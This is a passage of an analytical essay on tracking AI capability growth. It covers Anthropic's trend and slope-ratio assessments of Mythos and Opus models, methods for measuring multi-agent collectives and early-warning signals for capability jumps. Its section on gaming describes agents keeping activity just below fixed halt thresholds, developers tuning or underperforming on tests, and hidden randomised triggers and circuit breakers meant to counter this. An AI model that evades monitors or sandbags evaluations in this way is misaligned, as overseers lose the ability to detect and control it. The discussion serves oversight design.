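Later models could show whether Mythos Preview was the start of an acceleration or a single jump. The table compares them with the trend line through Anthropic's models before Mythos Preview.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Position relative to the earlier trend | Used in the slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 5.8 points above | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 | April | 1.0 point above | No |
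| Opus 4.8 | May | On the line | No |
| Mythos 5 | June | Above by a similar amount to Mythos Preview | Yes |
| Opus 5 | July | Above | No |

Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview, and its score was within the old trend's margin of error. The blogger Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as further evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a larger model, and noted that Anthropic had probably evaluated it after a longer delay. Moving to a larger model would produce a one-time gain. But Mythos Preview could not have contributed much to Opus 4.7 in nine days, so this result couldn't show whether it would speed up later research. Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of the slope ratio because the ratio uses only models that set a new record.

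Mythos 5, which Anthropic scored at 161.3 in June (95 per cent interval 157.3 to 165.4), was a better test. Anthropic argued that a feedback loop would have pushed Mythos 5 further above the old line than Mythos Preview was. Instead, the two were about equally far above it, as if the line had moved up once and then continued at the old slope. In the card, Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with the old line and did not report a new slope ratio.

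The central figures support Anthropic's reading. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points more than the best version of Mythos Preview, released 63 days earlier, a rate of about 14 points a year. But the errors are large for such a short period. If they are independent, the 95 per cent interval for that rate runs from a fall of 16 points a year to a rise of 44. The upper end is as fast as the rise that led to Mythos Preview. The June result therefore made a continuing acceleration less likely but did not come close to ruling it out.

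Anthropic also relied on internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its work. It published only some of these, and reported that they were "well short" of showing a lasting doubling caused by AI. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's ability. METR considered the results consistent with roughly normal progress, but it had relied partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic and wanted more time and data for a confident assessment.

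In July Anthropic reported a score of 162.1 for Opus 5, nominally the company's highest so far, with an interval of 158.0 to 167.3. Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the old trend, so the size of the Mythos models can't fully explain why models scored above that trend, although a larger model can help to train a smaller one. Anthropic called the picture inconclusive and did not interpret the score as a further acceleration.

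Anthropic again left the new model, Opus 5, out of the slope ratio, as it had with Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Those two had scored below Mythos Preview, whereas Opus 5 scored slightly above Mythos 5. Anthropic said the difference was too small to be statistically meaningful, but it had counted Mythos 5 as a new record even though the intervals for Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview also overlap. Including Opus 5 would have flattened the later line, since it gained only 0.8 points in the 45 days after Mythos 5, so the exclusion did not hide an acceleration. Still, a company that measures its own threshold should decide beforehand which models count.

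The longer comparison also favours a single jump. Opus 5 scored about 17 points above Opus 4.5's April score, a gain over eight months of 1.6 times Anterola and colleagues' baseline. This figure is approximate because the index has been refitted. Even so, Anthropic had not gained the extra year of progress that Mythos Preview's pace would have produced by July.

Anthropic added in July that its internal measures showed no sudden change when staff started to use Opus 5, and that it would have expected wider adoption if the model had been much better at research. It described those measures as "short" of a lasting doubling, whereas the June card had called them "well short". The change in wording may mean nothing, but outsiders can't see the measures and have little other evidence.

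For Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic added a test called CoBench and broader metrics to its assessment of how much AI speeds up its research. It concluded that the model's effect on internal progress was in line with current trends, and METR's test results were consistent with this. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the model's score was right on the index's "Mythos-era trend", and Anthropic used this score as a proxy for whether the previous model had sped up research and whether the new one would.

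A trend line that starts with Mythos Preview is useful for detecting further acceleration, just as restarting a CUSUM chart after a jump is useful for detecting the next one. But such a line treats the jump to Mythos Preview as normal. If Anthropic measured progress only against a line like this, several jumps in a row could each look ordinary, so Anthropic also needs to report how far new models are from the line it drew before April 2026.

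## Measuring the growth of a collective's capability

Anthropic could measure its own rate of progress because it holds both its models and its tests. No organisation holds both for a network of agents with many owners. Anyone who wants to measure such a network has to decide what to count and then find out who has the data.

### Signs of a patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues would recognise a patchwork AGI when groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no single member could, across enough domains to count as general. Monitors could look for early signs by tracking the hardest tasks that groups complete and the rate at which new collaborations produce new abilities. They could also search the interaction graph, which records which agents communicate with each other, for stable, densely connected groups that might act as "intelligence cores".

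| Sign | Data needed | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that no member can solve alone | Results for the group and for its members on the same tasks | Owners of the agents |
| Hardest tasks that groups complete | Completed tasks, their difficulty and the agents involved | Customers, and the company that runs the orchestrator |
| New abilities from new collaborations | A dated history of who worked with whom and what they could do before | Platforms, if they keep logs |
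| Stable, dense groups | Sender, recipient, time and size of each message | Platforms and network operators |

Showing that no member could have solved a task alone is the most direct evidence, but it requires a lot of testing. Trying 200 agents on 100 tasks takes 20,000 runs, although an evaluator can avoid most of them by testing only the strongest agents. The difficulty of completed tasks is easier to track because customers already generate the data through normal use. But customers may give a network harder work only because they trust it more, so a monitor would have to set some of the tasks.

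Tomašev and colleagues do not explain how to tell a new ability from an improved old one. Even with an agreed list of abilities, a simple count could mislead. Suppose 1,000 new collaborations produce 5 new abilities in January, and 4,000 produce 20 in June. The network is gaining abilities four times as fast, but the number per collaboration has not changed, so the increase comes from more contact between agents rather than better orchestration.

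Message records are the easiest data to collect automatically, but they are the weakest evidence of capability. Agents that exchange many messages may be solving a hard problem or sending each other spam. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want monitors to look above all for sudden jumps in problem-solving that coincide with closer coordination and a build-up of resources.

### Collective gain

Collective gain is how much better a collective does than its best member would with the same computing budget. Suppose the best agent alone solves 40 of 100 tasks. With the collective's budget, which lets it work for longer or make several attempts, it solves 52. The collective solves 61. The gain is 9 tasks, not 21, because the agent could solve the other 12 alone with more computing power.

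A gain of 9 could still be chance. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 100 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 100) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −5 to 23. It would take about 540 tasks to bring the standard error down to 3 points. Comparing the results task by task also helps. If the collective solved 15 tasks that the agent failed and failed 6 that the agent solved, the standard error with 100 tasks would be about 4.5 points.

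Measuring growth takes even more data. If two yearly gains each have a standard error of 3 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 4.2 points. A rise from 9 to 13 points would therefore be less than one standard error. For that rise to equal two standard errors, the evaluator would need about 2,400 tasks each year.

A collective can also become more capable while its gain over a single agent shrinks. If the single agent improves from 52 to 75 tasks and the collective from 61 to 80, the gain falls from 9 to 5, although the collective solves 19 more tasks. Monitors therefore need the collective's own score to measure its capability, and the gain to measure how much of that capability tests of individual agents would miss.

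Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a ratio instead of a difference. In the example, the ratio falls from 1.17 to 1.07. A ratio makes it easier to compare tasks with different scoring systems, but it is unstable when the single agent almost always fails. If the agent solves three tasks instead of one and the collective's score stays the same, the ratio falls to a third of its previous value. Fan and colleagues would measure the budget differently for different tasks, for example in tokens, attempts or tool uses. Monitors would have to choose the measure in advance, since a group whose agents exchange many messages may appear to use few resources by one measure and many by another.

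### Stricter comparisons

The comparison also depends on how well a single agent uses the extra computing power. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares each group with as many independent agents as would use the same number of tokens. The group first has to beat one agent, then a majority vote among the independent agents. The strictest standard is the chance that at least one of the independent agents is right. Even a perfect judge choosing among their answers could not exceed that, so a group that does must have found some answers through communication.

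He and colleagues tested groups of four Qwen3.8-27B agents. On difficult science questions that every agent saw in full, the groups did no better than one agent. The results differed greatly on HiddenBench, a set of decisions in which each agent has only some of the important facts and the facts they all share point to a wrong answer. Groups that debated for two rounds were right 69 per cent of the time, which beat the vote but not the strictest standard. Groups whose members simply passed on their facts were right 96 per cent of the time, 31 points above that standard.

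However, a single agent with all the facts and the same budget was right 94 per cent of the time. The group therefore beat agents that lacked some of the facts by 31 points, but beat the one that had them all by only about 2. Both gaps matter for patchwork AGI, whose members would have different tools and data. The larger gap measures how much the network adds to its members as they are, and the smaller one measures how much of that advantage would remain if a single agent had all the members' tools and data.

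He and colleagues also trained groups over several generations, with agents learning from their predecessors' outputs that had passed an automatic check. On planning problems, the success rate of a group of four smaller agents rose from 61 to 94 per cent in three generations. But the success rate of a single agent's first drafts also rose, from 37 to 63 per cent, so the group's lead grew by only 7 points. The share of responses that reached the token limit halved, and He and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from shorter thinking. In one of their experiments where facts were divided among the agents, however, a round of training improved the group's performance although its members were no more accurate alone. A monitor would need separate scores for the members to tell these cases apart.

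### Do groups have a general ability?

A monitor would need far fewer tests if collectives had a general ability that showed up in every kind of task. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor, *g*. In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and four colleagues reported a similar factor for human groups. They gave 40 groups of three people a set of tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. One factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in the groups' scores. It correlated at 0.52 with performance on a further, more complex task, but only weakly with the members' individual intelligence. In a second study, with 152 groups, the correlation with a further task was 0.28.

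*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 19 samples, seven of them from researchers independent of Woolley and her co-authors. All the independent attempts to reproduce the factor failed partly or completely, while all those by Woolley and her collaborators succeeded. The factor's average correlation with performance on other tasks was 0.26, and about 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect such relationships reliably.

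Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, describe evidence for and against a single general factor in group performance. In a meta-analysis of 22 studies covering 1,356 groups, Woolley's collaborators found that one factor explained 44 per cent of the variation, but they included only studies that used their own set of tests. Bates and Gupta had found that members' average intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, which would leave little for a separate group factor to explain. In Rowe, Hattie and Munro's own experiment, two factors fitted the results better than one, but the experiment had only 29 groups, too few to settle the matter.

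We can't safely assume that a short set of tests can stand in for the others when measuring AI collectives. In work by He and colleagues, agents gained a great deal from cooperation on one kind of task and nothing on another. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) likewise separates tasks in which one right answer is enough from those in which the members' errors average out. Even a well-established factor would not measure growth alone, because it describes how groups differ from each other. If every collective improved by the same amount, their ranking and the share of variation explained by the factor could stay the same.

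### Measuring coordination and behaviour

Some methods look for signs that agents are working as a unit, without testing what they can do. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measures synergy, which is information that agents provide jointly but not individually. The earlier example of three coin tosses is a case of pure synergy, since only all three results together reveal whether the number of heads is odd. One of Riedl's tests calculates

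score = *I*(group now; group next) − sum of *I*(each agent now; group next)

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A positive score means the group's present state predicts its next state better than the agents' separate contributions added together.

Riedl applied this to 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. Each agent chose a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see each other's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. A third of the groups got plain instructions, a third also got a personality for each agent, and a third got personalities and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

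The pooled results showed synergy under all three sets of instructions. But only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed the test at the 5 per cent significance level, no more than chance would produce, so someone monitoring a single network could not rely on such a test. Riedl also measured how well the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error. The guesses predicted it only in groups whose agents were told to think about the others, yet those groups did not succeed significantly more often. A measure of coordination can therefore change a great deal without any detectable change in ability.

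Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about the outcome. They see it as an advantage that this criterion does not depend on how an evaluator scores performance, as many reported jumps in language models did. A full breakdown of the information requires too much calculation to be practical for six or more variables, so researchers usually examine pairs or triplets. A network of 1,000 agents still has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triplets, and examining them might miss an ability that needs four agents at once.

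Tomašev and colleagues also point to a method for detecting abrupt changes in behaviour, from *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025). Bridgeford and Helm ask agents the same questions at different times and convert their answers into positions on a map, where agents that answer alike are close together. They then test statistically whether an agent or a group has moved further than random variation in its answers would explain.

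The study tested this method on 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress. Each agent combined the same language model with one politician's Twitter posts. At 14 points between 2018 and 2024, each agent answered 100 questions on each of three topics, answering every question 25 times. Answers about public health shifted most in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. Answers about sweets, the control topic, showed no such pattern.

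In simulations, the test for single agents gave false alarms 5 to 10 per cent of the time, so a monitor tracking 99 agents should expect about five to ten false alarms in each round. The test for groups mostly stayed near the intended 5 per cent. Neither test shows whether the agents have become more capable, because an agent can move on the map by changing its opinions as well as by learning a skill. A monitor could still use an alarm to decide when to run capability tests. The method also requires permission to ask the agents thousands of questions, which an outsider may not get.

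### Measurements of a deployed network

Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents, appeared in early 2026 and soon had more than two million members. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the network in *Superminds Test* by adding their own agents, which posed as ordinary members, posted problems and waited for replies.

The hardest test used 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. No other agent commented on 98.4 per cent of them, and only 0.19 per cent received a correct answer in any comment. Two models that commonly power Moltbook's agents answered 7.0 and 15.7 per cent correctly when working alone. On the 35 questions that received comments, the network answered 11.4 per cent correctly, compared with 14.3 and 20.0 per cent for the two models.

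Easier tasks showed that the agents' main problem was a lack of participation. Li and colleagues posted 103 school-level mathematics problems and scattered the necessary facts over several comments. Ninety-three of the problems received no reply, but 11 of the 12 attempts at a solution were correct. Even when agents only had to continue a sequence of numbers, in another test, 35 of 50 posts received no reply.

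These results show that Moltbook's agents did not spontaneously solve problems for strangers. They are weaker evidence about what the agents could do together if their owners gave them a shared task. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that a shared task may be what agents need to work together, since agents that had one in another incident that year coordinated to reach milestones that none could reach alone.

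Moltbook also showed little sign of an intelligence core. Discussions rarely went beyond one round of replies. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that no agents remained influential for long and no stable structure formed. Other researchers could check this because Moltbook's interactions are public, and *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) draws on an open archive of them. Most commercial networks of agents have no comparable public record.

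Repeating Li and colleagues' test every few months would detect a large change in participation. If the share of questions with comments doubled from 1.6 to 3.2 per cent, the increase would be more than three standard errors. But 35 answered questions are too few to track changes in the quality of the answers.

No one appears to have published repeated measurements of a deployed collective's capability over time. Li and colleagues measured capability only once, Bridgeford and Helm tracked behaviour rather than capability, and He and colleagues measured successive generations of training in a laboratory.

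### Obstacles to a series over time

Tracking the same agents over time is hard because owners can copy, delete and rename them, and agents can create others to act for them. If an owner replaces 20 agents that work closely together with fresh copies under new names every week, the interaction graph will show a new dense group each week and none that lasts. Conversely, one agent operating under 20 names may look like a group of 20. Tomašev and colleagues propose a registry that gives each agent, including those created by other agents, a permanent cryptographic identity tied to its legal owner. This would help with names, but a monitor would also need to know which agents share a model or a memory.

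People can also supply abilities that the agents lack. If people took the decisive step in 12 of the 61 tasks solved in the earlier example, the agents alone solved at most 49, fewer than the 52 that the best agent solved with the same budget. The apparent gain would be entirely due to people. Moltbook has the same problem. *MoltNet* (2026) cites research that traced many of its viral episodes to humans, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) notes a continuing debate about how many of its members are really agents. An evaluator can repeat a test without human help, but removing people from a working network may stop the work altogether. In that case, the evaluator needs logs that show who did each step and who set the goal.

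Those logs are often divided between companies. A travel agent's AI might request a price from an airline's agent, a payment from a bank's agent and a document from a translator's agent. Each company would log only its own transaction, which would look routine, so the logs would have to be combined to show what the network had achieved. Tomašev and colleagues propose standardised logs of prompts, tool use and the state of the environment, together with a tamper-proof ledger of transactions, for controlled markets in which agents would have to register. Most companies would be reluctant to share such records voluntarily because they contain customers' data and trade secrets.

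Finally, measuring a growth rate requires a stable set of tasks. If the tasks change every year, a higher score may only mean that the new ones are easier, but if they stay the same, they become less informative over time, as benchmarks for single models do. He and colleagues avoided both problems by testing each generation and its predecessor on the same new tasks. This works in a laboratory that has kept the earlier agents, but nobody can restart last year's version of an open network, because its owners have since changed its models, tools and data.

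Someone monitoring an open network could instead replace only some of the tasks each time and use the rest to link one year's results to the next. The Epoch Capabilities Index similarly links models through shared benchmarks. It could include collectives if each were tested on several of the same benchmarks and its operator recorded which agents and people took part and how much computing power they used.

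## Choosing between threshold tests and trend monitoring

With a single index covering both models and collectives, a monitor could run threshold tests and follow a trend on the same scale. The usefulness of each method depends on whether capability reaches the threshold gradually or suddenly.

### Four ways to reach the same threshold

Suppose the index is at 100 and rises 14 points a year, and safeguards become necessary at 128. The monitor extrapolates the trend, runs a threshold test every three months, and runs an acceleration detector that takes three months to report a change.

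| What happens | Threshold crossed | Extrapolation made at the start | Acceleration detector | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stays steady | Month 24 | Correct | No alarm, correctly | "Yes" in month 24 |
| Growth doubles in month 6 | Month 15 | Nine months too late | Alarm in month 9 | "Yes" in month 15 |
| A new orchestrator adds 25 points in month 6 | Month 6 | 18 months too late | No lasting acceleration to find | "Yes" in month 6 or month 9 |
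| Only collectives improve, but the monitor tests only single models | Unknown to the monitor | No crossing forecast | No alarm | "No" every time |

If growth stays steady, extrapolation is the most useful method because it gives two years' notice. The predicted date is only as accurate as the estimated growth rate. At 12 points a year the crossing would come in month 28, and at 16 it would come in month 21. The detector has nothing to find, although real detectors often raise false alarms anyway.

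When growth doubles, the index stands at 107. It covers the remaining 21 points in nine months instead of 18, so the alarm in month 9 leaves six months to prepare. More generally:

warning time = points left ÷ new rate − detection delay

Assuming the same delay, if growth had quadrupled, the warning would have been six weeks. If it had risen eightfold, the alarm would have come about three weeks after the crossing. The assumption is reasonable because the detector that Ho and colleagues simulated found large accelerations hardly any sooner than small ones. Outsiders may have less time, because a company can keep its models internal. If they learn of the doubling seven and a half months late, they have only six weeks.

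The new orchestrator raises the index from 107 to 132 at once, after which growth returns to 14 points a year. Neither method signals this jump in advance. On the trend chart, it first appears as a single outlier, which could also come from a faulty test or leaked questions. A threshold test detects the crossing immediately if it is run just after the orchestrator is introduced, but if the last test was the day before, the monitor waits three months for the next one.

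If only groups of models improve, scores for single models won't show the change, so trend monitoring also has to measure how much models gain from working together. Most published capability trends cover single models, so they would already miss such a change.

### Whether a jump can be foreseen

Researchers who study sudden shifts in nature look for a warning sign called critical slowing down, which the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues popularised in a 2009 review. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) lists ecosystems, the climate and epileptic seizures among the subjects where researchers have applied it.

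A system in a stable state returns to that state after a small disturbance. Near a tipping point, where a small change can cause a large and lasting shift, the forces that pull the system back become weaker. It therefore recovers more slowly and varies more. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the standard formulas. If disturbances die away at a rate *r* and random shocks have strength *σ*, then

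correlation between states a time *t* apart = e^(−*rt*)

variance = *σ*² / (2*r*)

If *r* falls from 1 to 0.1 per month, the correlation between one month and the next rises from 0.37 to 0.90, and the variance grows tenfold. An observer can measure both without knowing what drives the system.

The method works only if the system approaches the tipping point slowly. A large shock can push a system past the tipping point while it still recovers quickly from small ones, and a sudden change from outside leaves no time for the system to weaken gradually. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that even when the approach is slow, the warning signs may appear only very close to the tipping point.

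The medical evidence is mixed. *Network resilience* (2020) describes a study that recorded emotions ten times a day over 239 days and found warning signs before shifts into depressive symptoms. It adds that in noisy biological systems, slowing down does not always mean a transition is coming. *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) reports no such slowing before seizures, one of the best-known applications of this warning sign.

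A new orchestrator is a sudden change from outside, so there is no reason to expect slowing down before it. Capability also has no obvious normal level to return to, since it rises as developers improve their systems. A monitor could instead track something that does have a normal level, such as how quickly a network clears its backlog after some agents fail. Slower recovery might mean the network is close to a change, but that change could as easily be a breakdown as a gain in ability.

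No published study appears to have used critical slowing down to forecast a gain in an AI system's capability. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) found this slowing in generated text. A model produces two kinds of output depending on its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, and the statistics of the text took longer to settle at intermediate temperatures. The effect appeared after about 100 training steps, but it describes the model's writing and doesn't show what the model is about to learn.

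Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, tested for critical slowing down in a simulated community of 25 agents that had to gather resources to survive. The community's population changed abruptly when about a quarter of the agents had instructions that removed benevolence from their values, so the tipping point concerned survival rather than ability. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, draws on about 200 papers to map fifteen concepts from dynamical systems onto language models, but does not include critical slowing down.

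Researchers have had more success with signals designed for one kind of transition. One example is grokking, a delayed jump from memorising to generalising. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used oscillations early in training to predict whether the jump would come. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers and repeatedly updated copies of them on two batches of data to check how much the result depended on the order of the batches. In 26 of the 27 runs that grokked, the order began to matter much more before the jump. In the slowest training, this signal appeared 3 to 10 per cent of the way to the jump.

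A signal also has to avoid false alarms when no jump is coming. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports the trade-off between false alarms and warning time. Howe found that one general-purpose measure seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms on new runs and had mostly been detecting the experiment's own changes to training. Another forecaster gave few false alarms under ordinary training but lost its warning time when the training method changed. That is a serious weakness if the forecaster is used to monitor companies, because they change their training methods all the time. Companies also usually train each large model only once, so they have no comparison runs in which the ability could not appear.

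In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) predicted tipping points in groups of agents by testing agents one at a time. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. On one sparse network, a post about gun rights spread from 1.6 per cent of agents to 73 per cent.

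To predict such cascades, the researchers varied how many contacts a single agent had and how many of them had shared a post. They asked the agent for its decision 200 times for each combination, then calculated how a whole network would behave. The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the tipping points, but only when the calculation included the number of contacts each agent had. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared. When 20 of its 100 contacts had shared it, the agent shared it 20 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post.

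Spreading a post is much simpler than solving a problem, and these agents had no memory. Still, the study suggests that measuring how agents perform under a new orchestrator in a closed test environment, before connecting it to the network, could give warning of a jump. In the worked example, a one-month trial before month 6 could have revealed the extra 25 points in time. Somebody has to know that the orchestrator exists to run the trial, so this method would miss one that an automated process introduced unannounced.

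### Gaming and undisclosed triggers

Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to evade fixed thresholds by keeping their activity just below them, for example by spacing out transactions to avoid triggering an automatic halt. They therefore want monitors to use changing, hidden measures, as financial auditors do, and to keep agents from learning what triggers an intervention.

Suppose a network halts any group of agents that makes more than 1,000 transactions a minute. A group that knows this can make 990 indefinitely. If the monitor instead draws a secret limit between 600 and 1,000 each day, a group making 800 has a 50 per cent chance of being halted on any day and a 97 per cent chance within five days. But the monitor would then also halt harmless activity. An honest group making 700 transactions a minute would be halted on one day in four.

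Developers can also game tests to raise or lower their scores. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking but released a substantially different model. A company competing for customers wants a high score, but one that hopes to avoid costly safeguards benefits from a low one. Keeping questions secret and replacing them regularly makes it harder to train a model on the test. But a developer can still make too little effort to draw out its model's best performance, so outside evaluators also need access to the model.

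Keeping a rule secret is also dangerous when it applies to a company, because the company can move its trigger after seeing an inconvenient result and outsiders cannot tell. Public rules prevent this and let competitors see that they face the same standard. They also let critics find mistakes, as Redwood Research did with the productivity argument for Claude Mythos Preview.

Tomašev and colleagues want to hide triggers from the agents in a market, but they also call for agent developers to disclose incidents, capability evaluations and resource use, so secrecy and disclosure conflict less than they seem to. A monitor can publish which capability matters, what will happen when a system reaches it and how uncertain results will count, while keeping the test questions and exact operating limits secret. An independent auditor should receive the secret part beforehand. The monitor could also publish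 a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which reveals nothing at the time but later lets anyone check that the limits did not change. Howe did something similar by publishing each forecasting rule, with a timestamp, before running the experiment that tested it.

### A combined procedure

Threshold tests and trend monitoring fail in different circumstances, so a monitor should use both and require stronger evidence for more burdensome responses. The following procedure combines existing practices with proposals.

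| Signal | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration alarm, or one reading far above the trend | Closer look: repeat the measurement, check the scoring and harness, ask the developer for internal data | Anthropic does some of this for its own models; outsiders have no general right to the data |
| Signal survives the closer look, or the forecast crossing is near | Full threshold test of the model and of collectives that use it | Developers test models; regular tests of collectives are a proposal |
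| New orchestrator, or a major change to a harness | Full test before wide use | Proposal |
| Test shows a crossing or cannot rule one out | Safeguards | Developers have done this for some models; a general rule is a proposal |
| Sudden burst of activity in a network of agents | Temporary limits, then analysis | Proposal |

Only the sudden burst calls for action before analysis, because agents can act faster than people can investigate. Tomašev and colleagues borrow circuit breakers from financial markets. The mildest would raise the cost of transactions or slow down particular agents, and the strongest would pause all non-essential activity. Triggers could include one group taking an unusual share of computing power, a rapid increase in new agents or tools, or a spike in benchmark scores. Activity would resume once analysts had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

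For the slower decisions, Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and other once-remarkable thresholds without dramatic changes in policy, partly because people disputed what each result meant. But in the same report, they also want a demonstrated dangerous capability to trigger safeguards before release. One way to satisfy both concerns is to make the tests automatic and the safeguards a default, which a company can lift only by publishing its reasons. This would reverse the burden of proof in the Mythos Preview decision.

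The interval between full tests should depend on the growth rate. Sarma and colleagues already consider annual assessments too slow if powerful systems arrive within a few years. Rearranging the earlier calculation of the safety margin gives a simple rule:

longest safe interval = safety margin ÷ growth rate − time to test − time to add safeguards

A developer that has a margin of 14 points and needs one month for testing and two for safeguards can wait nine months between tests if growth is 14 points a year. At 28 points a year the interval falls by two-thirds, to three months, because testing and safeguards still take three months. At 56 points a year it falls to zero. No testing schedule is fast enough at that rate, so the developer must prepare safeguards in advance or start with a larger margin.

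A cautious monitor would use the highest growth rate that the data support. A suspected acceleration would then shorten the interval between tests before anyone knows whether it is real, and a false alarm would only lead to a few extra tests. The extra tests should include some for more severe dangers, as Bova and colleagues recommend.

Signals will often disagree. If the trend speeds up but the threshold test is negative, the result can stand for now, but evaluators should check that the test is hard enough and that they drew out the model's full ability. If the test is positive but the trend is flat, the cause may be leaked questions or a narrow skill that the index barely covers. Safeguards should then apply while evaluators repeat the test with new questions. When two trends disagree, as OpenAI's pretraining loss and the capability indices did in 2026, the faster one can set the testing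 interval, but it does not justify safeguards by itself. If a collective passes a test that all its members fail, the safeguards should cover the collective, for example by limiting which tools its agents can combine.

When further testing cannot resolve a disagreement in time, the decision depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If safeguards would prevent ten times as much harm as they cause, they are worth having whenever the chance that the threshold has been crossed exceeds 10 per cent. Sarma and colleagues caution that this reasoning can justify almost any precaution if the imagined harm is large enough, and that the losses from excessive caution, such as research nobody pursues, are hard to see. Monitors should therefore publish their estimates of the harm from each mistake before the test and set a review date for every provisional safeguard.
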